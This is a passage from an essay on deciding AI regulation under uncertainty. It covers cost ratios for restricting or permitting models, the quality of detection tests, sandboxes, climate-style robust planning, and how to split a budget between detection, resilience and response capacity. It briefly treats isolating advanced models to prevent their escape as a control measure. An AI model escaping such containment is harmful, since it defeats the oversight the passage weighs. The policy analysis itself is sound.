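Better tests widen the middle range, where regulators should wait for results. If permitting a harmful model would cost 1 million, the ratio in the example falls to 0.0019. Regulators should then still wait if d′ is 2, but restrict at once if it is 1. If the tests are useless, they should choose whichever of restricting or permitting has the lower expected cost, even if the difference is slight. Kaivanto uses this case to explain polarisation. People who distrust the science see no reason to wait for it, so they demand a ban or complete freedom depending on which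 error they fear more.

The ratio also depends on the measure. Suppose isolating the model costs 1, compared with 100 for the ban, and prevents half the harm, so that failing to isolate a harmful model costs 500. The ratio for isolation is (0.95 × 1) / (0.05 × 500) = 0.038. With a d′ of 1, regulators should require isolation at once but wait for test results before deciding on the ban, which has a ratio of 1.9. With a d′ of 2, even isolation could wait for the results, provided the testing is safe. That is a large assumption, because the Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation. Kaivanto's final check is to compare the measures that qualify and choose the one with the largest positive net benefit.

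In this model, the weak precautionary principle and a weak form of the innovation principle are compatible because they apply at opposite ends of one scale. The strong forms conflict because their supporters refuse to accept some losses, however large the gain.

Sandboxes, the limited trials that many financial regulators already run, cap the harm a mistake can do, which keeps the ratio in the middle range while everyone learns. Britain's medicines regulator opened one in 2024 for AI used as a medical device, where the uses and possible errors are fairly clear.

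Kaivanto thinks general-purpose models are unsuited to this approach. Their uses are open-ended, and their users include careless and malicious people. Nobody can identify all the ways a mistake could do harm, so nobody can calculate the ratio.

This objection also limits how well the model applies to releasing a general-purpose AI system outside a sandbox. The ratio is more useful for assessing one measure that addresses one danger, such as isolation to prevent escape. Even then, as Kaivanto admits, interest groups will dispute every number in the ratio.

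### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Climate policy has the same difficulty. Kunreuther, Heal and colleagues (2012), in *Risk Management and Climate Change*, point out that studies rarely agree on the probabilities, so analysts cannot effectively compare policies by their expected results. They favour robust decision-making, looking for measures that do tolerably well under many assumptions. Analysts test each plan against hundreds of possible futures, find out where it fails, and adjust it.

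*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compared robust planning with the precautionary principle and with maximising expected value. It used a simulated lake that can spoil abruptly once pollution passes an unknown level. Robust plans were preferable when the catastrophe was deeply uncertain and the planners had enough different options.

McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, estimated what robustness costs. They ran a standard model of the climate and the economy through 2,662 equally likely futures, in some of which warming shuts down a major Atlantic current. One of their rules scored each policy by

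β × (average result) + (1 − β) × (average of the worst 1 per cent),

where β, between 0 and 1, is the planner's confidence in the probabilities. With full confidence, the best policy cut emissions by about 15 per cent in 2015 and 40 per cent in 2100. With none, it cut them by more than 20 per cent and then about 80 per cent. An intermediate policy greatly improved the worst results for a small loss on average. But the trade-off ended in what McInerney and colleagues call a "cliff", where a little more protection in the worst cases cost a great deal on average.

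They also found that learning in 2075 whether the current was sensitive to warming mattered most to planners who gave weight to both average and worst-case outcomes. Planners who looked only at averages barely changed their plans, because the shutdown had little effect on the average. Those who looked only at the worst cases cut emissions heavily whatever they learned. Similarly, people who would restrict AI whatever the tests found have little use for better tests.

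The opening example can show the same trade-off. Suppose a budget can raise the chance of detection from 0.4 to 0.8, cut the remaining loss by a fifth through resilience, or achieve half of each improvement. The table gives the expected loss under three assumptions. The chance that action works stays at 0.8.

| Assumption | All on detection | Half on each | All on resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| People act on 90% of detected dangers | 4.24 | 5.11 | 5.70 |
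| People act on 20% of them | 8.72 | 8.14 | 7.49 |
| People act on 50%, and resilience fails | 6.80 | 7.60 | 8.40 |
| Average of the three | 6.59 | 6.95 | 7.19 |
| Worst of the three | 8.72 | 8.14 | 8.40 |

Compared with spending everything on detection, dividing the budget does 0.36 worse on average and 0.58 better in the worst case. Whether dividing it is worthwhile depends on how much the planner trusts the average, which gives each assumption equal weight. It also depends on which assumptions the analyst includes. For example, an analyst who leaves out the possibility that resilience fails will find a stronger case for spending on it.

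Response capacity could lower the loss in the second row. If half the budget went to detection and the other half raised the chance of action from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss would be 7.60, compared with 8.14 for detection and resilience. But if reluctant leaders ignored their new powers, the loss would be 9.04, higher than any in the table. Response capacity is therefore a safer investment when rules require leaders to use it.

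### Which beliefs support which split

Reformists are right to put most of the money into detection if leaders usually act on clear warnings, tests can separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and dangers leave time to respond. Supporters of if-then commitments can doubt that leaders usually act on clear warnings, because a commitment is meant to make action more likely, but they still need the other two conditions to hold.

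The orthodox school is right to prefer resilience if leaders tend to disbelieve warnings, or if the harm itself is the first clear sign, as long as society can recover. If leaders are willing but slow to act, response capacity should come first. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) lists three aims for governing AI under deep uncertainty: the capacity for early action that regulators can scale up, rules that adjust quickly, and risk thresholds suited to complex systems.

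If society could not recover from a harm and might have no time to respond, most of the money should go to precautions that are always in place, such as isolating every advanced model. Poor tests strengthen the case for this when missing a danger would be catastrophic, because they narrow the range of situations in which it makes sense to wait.

Critics of precaution are right to oppose a costly restriction if the danger is unlikely enough. If the chance that a model is harmful were 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent, the ratio for the ban would rise from 1.9 to about 100. With a d′ of 1, regulators should then permit the model without waiting for a test. But the ratio for isolation would be only about 2, so even these critics should let test results decide whether to require isolation.
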